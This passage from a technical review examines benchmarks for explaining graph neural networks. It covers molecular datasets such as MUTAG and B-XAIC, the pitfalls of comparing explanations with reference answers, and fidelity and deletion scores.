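Across all architectures, SubgraphX had the best average rank for graph classification, and GNNExplainer had the best for node classification. GCN was the easiest architecture to explain in the graph tasks and GIN the hardest. Longa and colleagues suspect that this is partly because researchers developed and tested most explainers on GCN. These averages are of limited use to someone with one particular network. For example, ChebNet was the hardest architecture to explain in the node tasks, yet on BA-Shapes the gradient method GradCAM scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on it for all three house roles.

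The rankings also hide large differences between classes, because Longa and colleagues kept only the best-explained class for each combination of network and explainer. The two House-Color classes differ only in whether the house is blue or green, but PGExplainer scored 0.03 on the blue class and 0.99 on the green class for the Set2Set network. Longa and colleagues attribute such gaps to "laziness", in which the network learns to detect one class and assigns the other by default. The three-node network does the same with "path". If the Set2Set network did this on House-Color, the low score reflects how the network works, and a better explainer wouldn't raise it much.

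The Stars dataset provides more direct evidence that a reference explanation can be wrong. Longa and colleagues gave the trained networks only the reference explanations, which were one, two, three or four disconnected stars without the random base. Every network put all of them in the class for three or four stars. The networks clearly didn't use the stars alone to tell the classes apart, so explanations that also included parts of the base may have been more accurate than their scores suggest.

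It is therefore safest to read each score in a benchmark table as applying only to that combination of explainer, network and dataset. Anyone choosing an explainer should test it on the architecture they intend to explain and check the scores for each class separately.

### Different seeds, different explanations

Even with the architecture held constant, explanations can change from one training run to the next. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, examined this for GNNExplainer. They trained three architectures (GCN, GIN and a graph attention network) to distinguish Barabási–Albert graphs from Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which edges join nodes purely at random. All graphs had 300 nodes and about three edges per node. Since these graphs contain no planted motif, the study used GNNExplainer's feature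 mask instead of its edge mask. Each node had four features:

- its number of neighbours, or degree
- the average degree of its neighbours
- its clustering coefficient, the share of its neighbours' possible links to each other that exist
- its core number, the largest k for which it belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least k neighbours

Every neural network reached 100% accuracy, but the importance of the features varied with the architecture, the number of layers (one to four), the size of the node representations and the random seed. Only the clustering coefficient was consistently unimportant. The results were similar on a harder task, in which the neural networks distinguished three kinds of randomised copies of real networks, such as a map of US air routes, again with 100% accuracy.

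Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov also object that degree was often not the most important feature, although the two types of graph differ mainly in how degrees are distributed. This criticism is less convincing, because core number alone can separate the two types. In a Barabási–Albert graph where each new node brings three edges, practically every node has a core number of exactly 3. In an Erdős–Rényi graph of the same density, about 6% of nodes have fewer than three neighbours and therefore a lower core number. Hubs make the average degree of neighbours informative too. A network that relied on either feature instead of degree would be just as accurate, and GNNExplainer would be right to report that feature.

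The variation between seeds is harder to dismiss, but its cause is unclear. The networks were retrained with each new seed, so they may have learned to rely on different features, in which case the explanations should differ. Alternatively, GNNExplainer's optimisation may have settled on different masks for networks that work similarly. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge both possibilities but can't separate them. Running GNNExplainer repeatedly on one trained network, changing only the explainer's seed, would show how much of the variation comes from the explainer.

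## Taking the answer from chemistry: MUTAG and later molecular benchmarks

Real molecules have no planted motifs, so researchers who test explainers on them have taken the reference explanation from chemistry. The best-known example is MUTAG, a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. According to the usual reference, a nitro group (NO₂) or an amino group (NH₂) makes a molecule mutagenic.

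### What MUTAG records

The labels come from the Ames test. Laboratories take *Salmonella* bacteria with a genetic defect that stops them from growing, expose them to a compound, and count the colonies that appear because a new mutation has reversed the defect. They often repeat the test with S9 mix, a liver extract, because liver enzymes can turn a harmless compound into a mutagenic one.

In *Structure-activity relationship of mutagenic aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds*, Debnath, Lopez de Compadre and colleagues (1991) reviewed published tests of over 200 nitro compounds on one bacterial strain and fitted a formula for mutagenicity to 188 of the compounds. The formula's main terms, neither of which is a subgraph, were hydrophobicity (how strongly a compound prefers oil to water) and the energy of the lowest unoccupied orbital, which indicates how readily the molecule accepts an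 electron.

In *Theories for mutagenicity*, Srinivasan, Muggleton and colleagues (1996) turned the data into a classification task. They labeled a compound active if the logarithm of its mutagenicity was positive, which made 125 of the 188 compounds active and 63 inactive. Because a logarithm of zero or less can still correspond to low mutagenicity, some "inactive" compounds may be weakly mutagenic.

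All 188 compounds contain a nitro group, so a network can't separate the classes by checking for NO₂, and an explainer that highlights NO₂ in an active molecule is highlighting a group that every inactive molecule also has. A network could count nitro groups, since the examples on Imperial College London's *Predicting mutagenicity* page for this dataset have one, two or three. It could also use the rings. Srinivasan and colleagues classified 89% of the compounds correctly with a linear regression on four inputs, one of which was whether a compound has three or more fused rings. Accuracy fell to 85% with only hydrophobicity and orbital energy, while always answering "active" would give 66%.

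### One name, several datasets

Papers on GNN explainers often use the same dataset name for different data. The original GNNExplainer and PGExplainer papers ran tests on 4,337 molecules, called them MUTAG and cited Debnath and colleagues, whose review covered only a small fraction of that number. *NICE* (2026) uses the same molecules under the name Mutagenicity and credits Kazius, McGuire and Bursi, who published them in 2005.

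Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, filtered this larger set to 2,301 molecules and named the result Mutag₀. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, filtered it to 1,768 but kept the name MUTAG. *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) lists MUTAG among existing benchmarks and gives the size of the 1,768-molecule version, but cites the 1991 review. *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* (2024) uses another "Mutagenicity" dataset, with roughly 6,500 molecules.

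| Molecules | Contents | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| 188 | nitro compounds only | Srinivasan and colleagues |
| 4,337 | Kazius, McGuire and Bursi's set | original GNNExplainer and PGExplainer tests, *NICE* |
| 2,301 | filtered from the 4,337 | Tan and colleagues |
| 1,768 | filtered from the 4,337 | Agarwal and colleagues |
| about 6,500 | a larger mutagenicity set | *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* |

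The number of graphs is the quickest way to tell which dataset a paper used. The citation is unreliable.

### Testing the NO₂ and NH₂ reference

Researchers also disagree about the reference explanation, mainly over the carbon rings. The original GNNExplainer tests counted the ring as mutagenic along with NH₂ and NO₂. The PGExplainer tests dropped it because carbon rings are common in both classes. In their survey, Yuan and colleagues name carbon rings and NO₂, while *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) gives a particular benzene ring and its NO₂ as the best explanation for one molecule. The choice of reference changes an explainer's score. An explainer that returns exactly the three atoms of a nitro group matches the PGExplainer reference perfectly, but its intersection over union with the nine atoms of ring and nitro group is only 0.33.

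A network may respond to a nitro group only when the group is attached to a ring. In that case, the ring belongs in the explanation even though both classes have it. Leaving it out for that reason assumes that a part matters only if it is more common in one class.

Tan and colleagues counted how often a nitro group attached to a benzene ring occurs in the 4,337 molecules.

| | With benzene–NO₂ | Without | Share with it |
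|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagens | 448 | 1,953 | 19% |
| Non-mutagens | 83 | 1,853 | 4% |

Mutagens make up 84% of the molecules that contain the benzene–NO₂ motif, but the motif alone is a poor labelling rule. Calling a molecule mutagenic exactly when it contains the motif would be right for 53% of the dataset, while calling every molecule mutagenic would be right for 55%. A network that does clearly better must also use other information.

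Amino groups might account for some of the remaining mutagens, but Tan and colleagues argue that NH₂ hardly matters in this dataset. They say that NH₂ needs enzymes to become fully mutagenic, and that Debnath and colleagues only included tests without enzymes. But that restriction applies to the nitro compounds from 1991, not to the 4,337 molecules in this dataset. Tan and colleagues also cite more relevant evidence, a low correlation between NH₂ and the classification result. However, Kazius and colleagues list aromatic amines (NH₂ attached to an aromatic ring) among their toxicophores, the structures they associate with mutagenicity. Tan and colleagues also call benzene–NO₂ the only discriminative motif in the dataset, which is hard to believe when four-fifths of the mutagens lack it.

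They kept only the molecules that obey the rule, the 448 mutagens with the motif and the 1,853 non-mutagens without it. In Mutag₀ the motif therefore determines the label exactly, as in BA-2Motifs. Their network reached 98% accuracy on this dataset, and GNNExplainer, which kept 15 bonds per molecule, recovered 85% of the reference bonds. But the filter discarded 81% of the mutagens, so success on Mutag₀ is weak evidence that a method can explain mutagenicity in general. It also doesn't show whether the network needs the ring or only the nitro group.

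Agarwal and colleagues filtered the molecules by five toxicophores: NH₂, NO₂, aliphatic halides, nitroso groups and azo-type groups. They say the 1,768 remaining molecules are those whose labels correspond to the presence or absence of these groups. That is 41% of the original set. Random labels would match about half the time, so the filter may have removed molecules for other reasons too. Their table of datasets lists only NH₂ and NO₂ as the reference. If the table is accurate, a mutagen that passed the filter because of an azo group has no reference explanation.

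Non-mutagens have no agreed reference explanation, so the PGExplainer tests scored only mutagens. *Global Concept Explanations* suggests that detoxifying groups, such as CF₃ and SO₃H, could serve as the explanation for some non-mutagens, and Kazius and colleagues mention both groups. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* instead gives a reason for each molecule shown. For one non-mutagen, its explainer highlighted carbon–nitrogen bonds, and the paper counts this as a success because those bonds are chemically stable. A justification found after seeing the output is weak evidence, because one can find some chemical reason for highlighting almost any bond.

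The reference motif does not always make a molecule mutagenic. Bacterial enzymes have to convert the nitro group into another form before it causes mutations, and the rest of the molecule can affect the outcome. Nitrobenzene consists of a benzene ring and a nitro group, the motif in Mutag₀, but it is not mutagenic. *Bacterial mutagenicity test data*, a collection from Japanese drug makers, reports that five of the nine nitrobenzenes tested were non-mutagenic.

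Models trained on such data can learn different rules. *Feature combination networks for the interpretation of statistical machine learning models* examines several models' predictions for 1-ethyl-2-nitrobenzene, which has an ethyl group next to its nitro group and is inactive in the Ames test. Four of the models had learned that the neighbouring group can cancel the nitro group's effect, while another had not. These were random forests and support vector machines, not GNNs, but the same problem arises when explaining GNNs. A single expert reason, such as "the nitro group", can't be the correct explanation of all the models if they have learned different rules.

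Evidence from GNNs supports this. Wang and Shen found that their network tended to predict "non-mutagen" unless it detected enough NO₂, much like the networks that learn to detect one class and assign the other by default. For such a network, no group in a non-mutagen is the reason for the prediction. In *GNNX-BENCH*, several explainers searched for a small change to a mutagen that would reverse the network's prediction. Only one removed the nitro group, which the paper considers the best answer for that molecule, but the others also reversed the prediction, so the network evidently depended on more than the nitro group an expert would cite.

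### Molecules labelled by a pattern

Later datasets avoid disputes about toxicology by asking a question with a definite answer. Agarwal and colleagues provide three:

- Benzene has 12,000 molecules, labelled by whether they contain a benzene ring.
- Fluoride-Carbonyl has 8,671, which are positive if they contain both fluorine and a carbonyl group (C=O).
- Alkane-Carbonyl molecules are positive if they contain both an unbranched alkane chain and a carbonyl group.

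The number of molecules in Alkane-Carbonyl is uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues give 1,125 in their text and 4,326 in their table. Proszewska and colleagues repeat the smaller number, and *NICE* repeats the larger. *NICE* also lists an average of 43.65 edges per molecule for Benzene and 30.77 for Mutagenicity, although Benzene's molecules are smaller. The Benzene figure apparently counts each bond twice.

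The pattern defines the labels, so the reference is the labelling rule itself and has no exceptions. A molecule can contain several copies of the pattern. If it has two benzene rings, either one is enough for the label, so Agarwal and colleagues treat each as a valid explanation and score the explainer by its highest intersection over union with any of them. This avoids the problem, described earlier for multi-motif datasets, of penalising an explainer for returning only one of two sufficient motifs.

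The table shows the scores for atoms when each explainer keeps the top 25%. GradCAM is a gradient method related to class activation mapping.

| Explainer | MUTAG (1,768) | Benzene | Fluoride-Carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.044 | 0.108 | 0.087 |
| Plain gradient | 0.022 | 0.122 | 0.132 |
| GradCAM | 0.085 | 0.291 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.091 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.031 | 0.129 | 0.094 |
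| PGExplainer | 0.046 | 0.169 | 0.079 |
| SubgraphX | 0.039 | 0.371 | 0.008 |

On MUTAG, only GradCAM clearly beats random selection. The cut-off partly explains the low scores. A quarter of a 29-atom molecule is about seven atoms, so a selection that includes all three atoms of a nitro group scores at most 3/7, or 0.43. But the explainers score far below that. Because the reference is so doubtful, we can't tell from the scores whether the explainers failed or the network had learned other signs of mutagenicity.

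A cleaner labelling rule doesn't remove the ambiguity. SubgraphX is the best explainer on Benzene and one of the two worst on Fluoride-Carbonyl. Integrated Gradients matches the benzene ring less well than random selection. Yet when Agarwal and colleagues ran the network on each explanation alone, the output for Integrated Gradients stayed closest to the original. Either the network uses more than the ring, or its output on a partial molecule is misleading.

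### B-XAIC and molecules where nothing should stand out

These benchmarks still don't define what an explainer should highlight when a molecule lacks the relevant structure, such as a benzene ring. AUROC can't be computed without a reference subgraph, so benchmarks that rely on it have to skip such molecules. Proszewska and colleagues built B-XAIC to include them.

The dataset contains 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of 2.5 million drug-like compounds. The sampling favoured rare classes to make the tasks less unbalanced. The average molecule has about 35 atoms. Each molecule has labels for seven yes-or-no tasks, and the dataset marks the atoms and bonds that belong to each pattern. An indole is a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring containing nitrogen. PAINS are structures that tend to give false positives in drug screening. A "null" case is a molecule in which no part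 is more relevant to the task than any other. The last column gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for GIN, the most accurate of the networks tested.

| Task | Positive | Null | GIN's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains boron | 2.2% | 97.8% | 99.96% |
| Contains phosphorus | 12.8% | 86.7% | 99.98% |
| Contains a halogen | 56.5% | 44.1% | 99.94% |
| Contains an indole | 36.9% | 63.3% | 98.32% |
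| Contains a PAINS pattern | 32.9% | 67.1% | 92.90% |
| More than four rings | 30.1% | 1.5% | 99.62% |
| A ring of more than six atoms | 5.5% | 1.4% | 92.98% |

In the first five tasks, almost every negative molecule is a null case. In the two ring tasks, a negative molecule usually has rings that are relevant to the answer, so null cases are rare. If the test set has the same proportions, its 5,000 molecules include only about 70 null cases for each ring task, although the ring tasks count as much as the others in the averages.

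Proszewska and colleagues write that GIN's F1 exceeds 98% on every task, but their results show about 93% for PAINS and large rings. The scores appear to be averages over both classes, weighted by class size. If so, a network that always predicted "no" would score about 92% on large rings, which means GIN has barely learned that task. A poor explanation there may therefore be due to GIN rather than the explainer.

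The benchmark scores the two kinds of case separately. When there is a relevant subgraph, it uses AUROC. In a null case, the explainer's weights should contain no outliers. If Q1 and Q3 are the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the weights, an outlier is any weight

below Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) or above Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1).

The explanation scores 1 if there are no outliers and 0 otherwise. Suppose eight atoms have the weights 0.40, 0.42, 0.44, 0.46, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54. Q1 is 0.435 and Q3 is 0.505, so the limits are 0.33 and 0.61, and the explanation scores 1. If the last weight were 0.70, it would score 0. The test adapts to each explainer's scale, which is necessary because one explainer may give every atom a weight near zero and another a weight near 4.5.

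The table shows the results for GIN, averaged over the tasks. Saliency is a plain gradient method. Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution are variants that change how gradients pass through ReLU. Input × Gradient multiplies each gradient by the input value. GraphMask learns which messages the network does not need, and Shapley value sampling averages the effect of adding each part over random orders.

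| Explainer | Atoms: null | Atoms: subgraph | Bonds: null | Bonds: subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Deconvolution | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
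| GraphMask | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| PGExplainer | – | – | 0.05 | 0.37 |

Saliency is good at finding a pattern that exists, but in about half of the null cases it still makes some atom stand out. A chemist who saw only its successes on positive molecules would trust it too much. GNNExplainer raises fewer false alarms, scoring 0.69 on null cases, but its score of 0.54 on subgraphs is barely better than a random ranking. Its higher null score is not evidence that it detects when a pattern is absent, because it may produce weights without outliers whether or not there is a pattern to find.

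For the same reason, it is misleading to rank explainers by the average of the two scores, as Proszewska and colleagues do. An explainer that gave every atom the same weight in every molecule would never produce an outlier, so it would score 1 on null cases. It would score 0.5 on subgraphs, because AUROC counts ties as half. Its average of 0.75 would beat the 0.69 reached by the best combination of network and explainer they tested. A null score is only informative if the same explainer also does well on subgraphs.

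The trade-off can be avoided. The best combination was Saliency applied to ProtGNN, a network that classifies its input by comparing it with learned prototypes. With GIN layers, this combination scored 0.64 on null cases and 0.74 on subgraphs.

The outlier test also has a flaw, since it can pass an explanation that highlights half of the molecule. If an explainer gives half of the atoms a weight of 1 and the other half 0, then Q1 is 0 and Q3 is 1, so no weight counts as an outlier.

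Null cases also assume that the networks rely on the intended patterns, which Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee. For example, if a molecule contains a benzene ring but no indole, a network might treat the ring as partial evidence for an indole and still answer "no". An explainer that highlighted the ring would be correct about the network, but it could score 0 because the labelling rule gives the ring no special importance.

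## Checking that the model relies on the planted subgraph

Two classifiers can both label every graph in BA-2Motifs correctly, and so have the same accuracy, but still need different explanations. For example, classifier A detects houses and outputs "cycle" if it finds none. Classifier B detects five-node rings with no edge across them and outputs "house" if it finds none.

When B classifies a graph as "house", a faithful explanation would highlight nothing, as with the three-node network's output "path". A benchmark would give that explanation a recall of zero, but would give a perfect score to one that outlined the house, which B never detected. The same problem arises for A on cycle graphs.

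Deleting parts of the input reveals the difference.

| Input | A (detects houses) | B (detects cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| House graph | house | house |
| House graph without the house | cycle | house |
| House graph without the edge shared by square and triangle | cycle | cycle |
| Cycle graph | cycle | cycle |
| Cycle graph without the cycle | cycle | house |

The second row shows that A relies on the house and B doesn't. But in the third row, deleting the shared edge leaves a five-node cycle, which B detects, so B's output does depend on that edge. An explanation containing only this edge would be defensible, yet its recall would be 1/6.

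Anyone using a benchmark can run the same check before scoring an explainer by deleting the planted subgraph from each test graph and counting how often the prediction changes. If the prediction rarely changes for one class, the reference scores for that class mean little. A change is weaker evidence that the network uses the planted subgraph, because the damage to the graph may itself change the prediction.

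### Five pitfalls

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) identified five pitfalls in comparing explanations with a reference. Chaszczewicz (2023) summarises them in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*.

Classifier B illustrates the default class. A default class can arise from a bias term, a constant that the final layer adds to a class score regardless of the graph. If the score for "house" is always 1, and the score for "cycle" exceeds 1 only when there is a ring, the network does not need to learn anything about houses. This is the "laziness" mentioned earlier. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* also found that explanations for the default class were unreliable on Grid-House.

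When the evidence is redundant, a network can classify a graph from only part of the motif. The base graphs in BA-2Motifs have no rings, so a triangle can only come from a house. A faithful explanation of a network that detects triangles has three edges, all in the reference, but its recall and intersection over union are only 0.5. Adding the house's other three edges would raise both scores to 1 but make the explanation less faithful to the network.

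A method can find some reference explanations without consulting the neural network. In BA-Shapes, every node of a house is at most two steps from the node being explained. Personalised PageRank exploits this by simulating a random walk that keeps restarting at the node being explained, then ranking other nodes by how often the walk visits them. Chaszczewicz reports that Amara and colleagues found that simple baselines of this kind almost always beat the more sophisticated explainers on the original motif datasets. A high score on these datasets is therefore not evidence that an explainer has extracted anything from the neural network.

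Weak models, the fourth pitfall, are the reason for the accuracy check in the scoring procedure described earlier.

The last pitfall is a mismatched architecture, which forces the network to process parts of the graph that the labelling rule ignores. Suppose a node's label depends on whether it has red neighbours, and the network averages over all neighbours. A node with two red and two grey neighbours gets a value of 0.5 for red, but would get 1 without the grey neighbours. The grey neighbours affect the network's output but not the label, so an explainer is right to assign them some importance.

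### Three replacement datasets

Faber and colleagues still preferred synthetic data with a known answer to deletion tests, so they designed three new tasks.

In Infection, the network has to determine how many steps a node is from the nearest infected node. The reference is the path between them. No part of the path is redundant, because a shorter path would mean a different class. Nodes five or more steps away share a default class and have no reference, so they are left out of the scores. The experiment code uses four layers by default, so messages travel four steps, the longest distance that has its own class.

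The second task, Community, is to assign nodes to communities. The third tests whether an explainer can distinguish negative evidence, meaning parts of the graph that count against the predicted class, from parts that make no difference. The network for this task has only one layer.

No explainer did well on all three. According to Chaszczewicz, the two methods designed for graphs, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, did poorly, and gradient methods had mixed results.

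Later work suggests that GNNExplainer's trouble with negative evidence comes partly from how people use it. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) shows that GNNExplainer keeps positive evidence and drops everything else, so negative and irrelevant edges look the same. In a task with two classes, running it again with the other class as the target keeps the negative evidence and drops the positive. The same paper recovered the reference paths on an infection task by searching for the longest path through edges scored by their gradients. A method designed to return paths has an advantage on that task, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work on tasks with other kinds of explanation.

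### Would a smaller motif do?

Redundant evidence can be found before a network is trained. Himmelhuber and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, used entropy to check whether parts of the house already determine the labels in BA-Shapes. If Y is the label and M records whether a motif is present, H(Y | M) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once M is known, and it is zero when M determines the label.

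BA-2Motifs makes a simple example. Half of its graphs are house graphs, so the entropy of the labels is 1 bit.

| What is known about the graph | Remaining entropy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit |
| Whether it contains a ring | 1 bit |
| Whether it contains a triangle | 0 |
| Whether it contains a house | 0 |

Every graph has a ring, so the second row provides no information. The triangle has half the edges of the whole house but provides as much information. On BA-Shapes, Himmelhuber and colleagues likewise found that triangles and squares suffice. They propose searching the data for the motifs that determine the label instead of assuming that the planted motif is the right reference.

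This check uses only the data, so it can show that a network could do the task using just a triangle, but not that it does so. It also doesn't account for what a network can compute. For example, the three-node network from the first section could not tell a triangle from a ring of four nodes.

Himmelhuber and colleagues also point out that the final step of many explainers, turning a soft mask into a definite subgraph, can change the network's prediction. When it does, the user sees a subgraph that doesn't preserve the prediction, even though the mask's weights did.

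### ShapeGGen and GraphXAI

Agarwal and colleagues tried to avoid the pitfalls with ShapeGGen, a program that generates datasets for node classification. It is part of GraphXAI, their library of datasets, explainers and scores. ShapeGGen works as follows:

1. Start many small subgraphs, each from one copy of a motif.
2. Attach further nodes to each motif, favouring motif nodes that already have many neighbours.
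3. Connect the subgraphs, rejecting any edge that would bring a node into contact with too many motifs.
4. Label each node by the number of motifs that its neighbours belong to, minus one.
5. Generate node features, some of which depend on the label.

The standard dataset, SG-Base, has over 10,000 nodes and consists of 1,200 subgraphs, each grown from a house. Every node has neighbours in either one house (class 0) or two (class 1). Since every node is close to a house, a model can't solve the task just by finding one.

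However, the design has at least three gaps. First, the label depends only on the houses that a node's neighbours belong to, while the reference for a three-layer network includes all motif nodes within three steps. An explainer that leaves out a house two or three steps away scores lower, even though that house may have no effect on the label.

A second gap is that a network may classify many nodes from their features and make little use of the houses, because four of the eleven features in SG-Base carry information about the label. Agarwal and colleagues provide a separate reference for the features, but neither that reference nor the one for the houses measures how much the network relies on each source. Finally, a node with only one neighbour can't be in contact with two houses, so a network can assign all such nodes to class 0 by counting neighbours. ShapeGGen avoids some of the old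 shortcuts, but it can't guarantee that a network uses the houses.

This makes the scores for SG-Base hard to interpret. The table shows the intersection over union for nodes when each explainer keeps the top 25%. It also shows unfaithfulness (lower is better), which compares the network's output on the original input with its output on the selected nodes alone.

| Explainer | Match with reference | Unfaithfulness |
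|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.254 |
| GradCAM | 0.222 | 0.452 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.557 |
| Plain gradient | 0.193 | 0.392 |
| Random selection | 0.148 | 0.579 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.142 | 0.545 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.133 | 0.541 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.534 |

SubgraphX is clearly best on both measures. GNNExplainer matches the reference less well than random selection, but its explanations preserve the network's output slightly better. This would make sense if the network used information outside the houses, although the difference in unfaithfulness is small.

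### Deleting the explanation, or everything else

Unfaithfulness is one of several scores that need no reference. The most common are Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. Let f(G) be the probability that the network gives to its predicted class for a graph G, and let S be the explanation. Then

Fidelity+ = f(G) − f(G without S)

Fidelity− = f(G) − f(S alone)

Fidelity+ measures necessity, or how much the network's predictions worsen when the explanation is removed from the input. Fidelity− measures sufficiency, or how much they worsen when the network is given only the explanation. Fidelity+ should be high and Fidelity− should be close to zero.

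Suppose the network gives "house" a probability of 0.95 for the whole graph, 0.40 after the explanation is removed, and 0.90 for the explanation alone. Fidelity+ is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, and Fidelity− is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Both values are good. Amara and colleagues combine the two into a single score. With equal weights, this score is the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−, which here is 2 × 0.55 × 0.95 / (0.55 + 0.95) = 0.70.

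Other versions only record whether the predicted class changes. With two classes, a drop to 0.40 changes the prediction and a drop to 0.90 doesn't, so the explanation would count as both necessary and sufficient. These versions ignore the size of the drop, so a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 counts fully, while a drop from 0.99 to 0.51 doesn't count at all.

These scores apply to explanations of single predictions. A model-level pattern isn't taken from any particular graph, so there is no graph to delete it from. For rules and surrogate models, "fidelity" usually means agreement with the network's predictions.

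Faber and colleagues objected to deletion tests partly because of redundancy. If a class depends on motif A or motif B, and a graph contains both, removing only one leaves the prediction unchanged. Each motif then has a Fidelity+ of zero, although the prediction depends on at least one of them being present.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) relates an explanation's sufficiency and necessity to the subgraphs that guarantee the prediction. Call a subgraph a minimal guarantee if it secures the prediction regardless of which other parts of the graph are kept, and no smaller part of it does. An explanation has the highest possible sufficiency exactly when it contains at least one minimal guarantee, and its necessity is above zero exactly when it overlaps with all of them. For a network that detects houses, a graph with two separate houses has two minimal guarantees, so an explanation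 consisting of one house is fully sufficient but has zero necessity. Explainers that look for the smallest sufficient subgraph will therefore fail a necessity test on such graphs.

Deletion scores also haven't ranked explainers consistently. Chaszczewicz reports that plain gradients did best overall in Amara and colleagues' comparison on ten real datasets, whereas Yuan and colleagues, using different datasets in their survey, found SubgraphX best by a wide margin. Amara and colleagues also made a decision tree for choosing an explainer, but when they tried it on a new dataset, the best explainer was one that the tree didn't recommend for any purpose.

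### When the cut graph is unlike the training data

Faber and colleagues also object that deletion produces out-of-distribution graphs. In BA-2Motifs, the training graphs have 25 nodes on average and always contain a ring. A house alone has five nodes, and a graph without its motif has no ring. Neither resembles the training graphs, so a drop in the network's score may be due to the unfamiliar input rather than the missing evidence.

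A network can pass both tests for the wrong reason. Suppose it uses the shortcut described earlier and, instead of detecting houses, outputs "house" whenever the average number of neighbours exceeds 2.04. The table shows its outputs for a typical house graph.

| Input | Nodes | Edges | Average number of neighbours | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | 25 | 26 | 2.08 | house |
| House removed | 20 | 19 | 1.90 | cycle |
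| House alone | 5 | 6 | 2.40 | house |
| House alone, with the other 20 nodes kept but unconnected | 25 | 6 | 0.48 | cycle |
| Whole graph without one edge of the base | 25 | 25 | 2.00 | cycle |

Removing the house changes the prediction and keeping only the house preserves it, so the house passes as necessary and sufficient. The same explanation fails the sufficiency test in the fourth row, where the test masks edges but leaves the other nodes in place. Papers that report fidelity should therefore state how they handle unconnected nodes.

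In the last row, deleting any edge changes the network's prediction, so a changed prediction after deleting the house doesn't show that the network relies on the house in particular. A simple control is to compare an explanation's Fidelity+ with that of a random subgraph of the same size. If the two are similar, a high score is no evidence for the explanation.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues proposed robust fidelity, which replaces one large cut with many small random ones. To test necessity, it removes each edge of the explanation with a fixed probability and averages the change in the output over many samples. To test sufficiency, it keeps the explanation intact and randomly removes edges from the rest of the graph. Most of the sampled graphs stay closer to the training data than a house motif on its own does.

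With a removal probability of 0.1, the sufficiency test distinguishes the network that uses the average number of neighbours from classifier A, which detects houses. There are 20 edges outside the house, and removing any of them changes the first network's prediction. The chance that all 20 remain is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so that network's prediction changes in 88% of samples, while classifier A's never changes. The necessity test can't distinguish the two networks, because both change their prediction if at least one of the six house edges is missing, which happens in 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% of samples. The best possible score for the house at this setting is therefore 0.47, so robust fidelity scores are only comparable if the removal probability is the same.

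Sampling reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The base of a BA-2Motifs graph is a tree, so deleting any edge in the base splits the graph in two, while every training graph is connected.

Retraining addresses the problem more directly. *Zorro* lists "remove and retrain" among the three dominant ways to evaluate explanations. GInX-Eval (2023) applies the idea to GNNs by removing the edges that an explainer ranks highest, continuing to train the network on the reduced graphs, and measuring how far its accuracy falls. Because the network has learned from graphs with missing edges, the fall can't be due to unfamiliar input. GInX-Eval found that many popular explainers, including gradient methods, did no better than a random choice of edges.

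However, the retrained network is not the one the explainer explained, and it may use evidence that the original ignored. Suppose a perfect explainer removes the six most important edges from every graph in BA-2Motifs. A house graph has 20 edges left and a cycle graph has 19, so a retrained network could still separate the classes by counting edges. Its accuracy wouldn't fall, and the explanations would look worthless. Retraining measures whether the removed edges carried information that isn't available elsewhere in the graph, not whether the original network used them.

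### Do deletion scores agree with reference scores?

If deletion scores ranked explainers in the same order as a reference does, one could use them with more confidence on data without a reference. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* tested this on the BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and Mutag₀ datasets. It defines the probability of sufficiency (PS) as the share of explanations that preserve the predicted class on their own, and the probability of necessity (PN) as the share whose removal changes it. F_NS is the harmonic mean of PS and PN.

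The paper compared the F_NS of four explainers with their F1 score against the reference. The fourth method, CF², is the paper's own.

| Explainer | BA-Shapes: F_NS | BA-Shapes: F1 | Tree-Cycles: F_NS | Tree-Cycles: F1 | Mutag₀: F_NS | Mutag₀: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 55.9 | 60.1 | 74.8 | 68.1 | 82.7 | 68.9 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 53.2 | 56.8 | 48.4 | 59.1 | 13.9 | 47.4 |
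| Gem | 56.5 | 64.2 | 46.0 | 57.2 | 79.6 | 54.7 |
| CF² | 72.1 | 66.6 | 90.1 | 75.7 | 98.7 | 72.6 |

Both scores rank the explainers identically on all three datasets, so the rank correlation is 1.00 on each. When accuracy replaces F1 as the reference score, two explainers swap places on BA-Shapes and two on Mutag₀, and Kendall's rank correlation drops to 0.66 on both.

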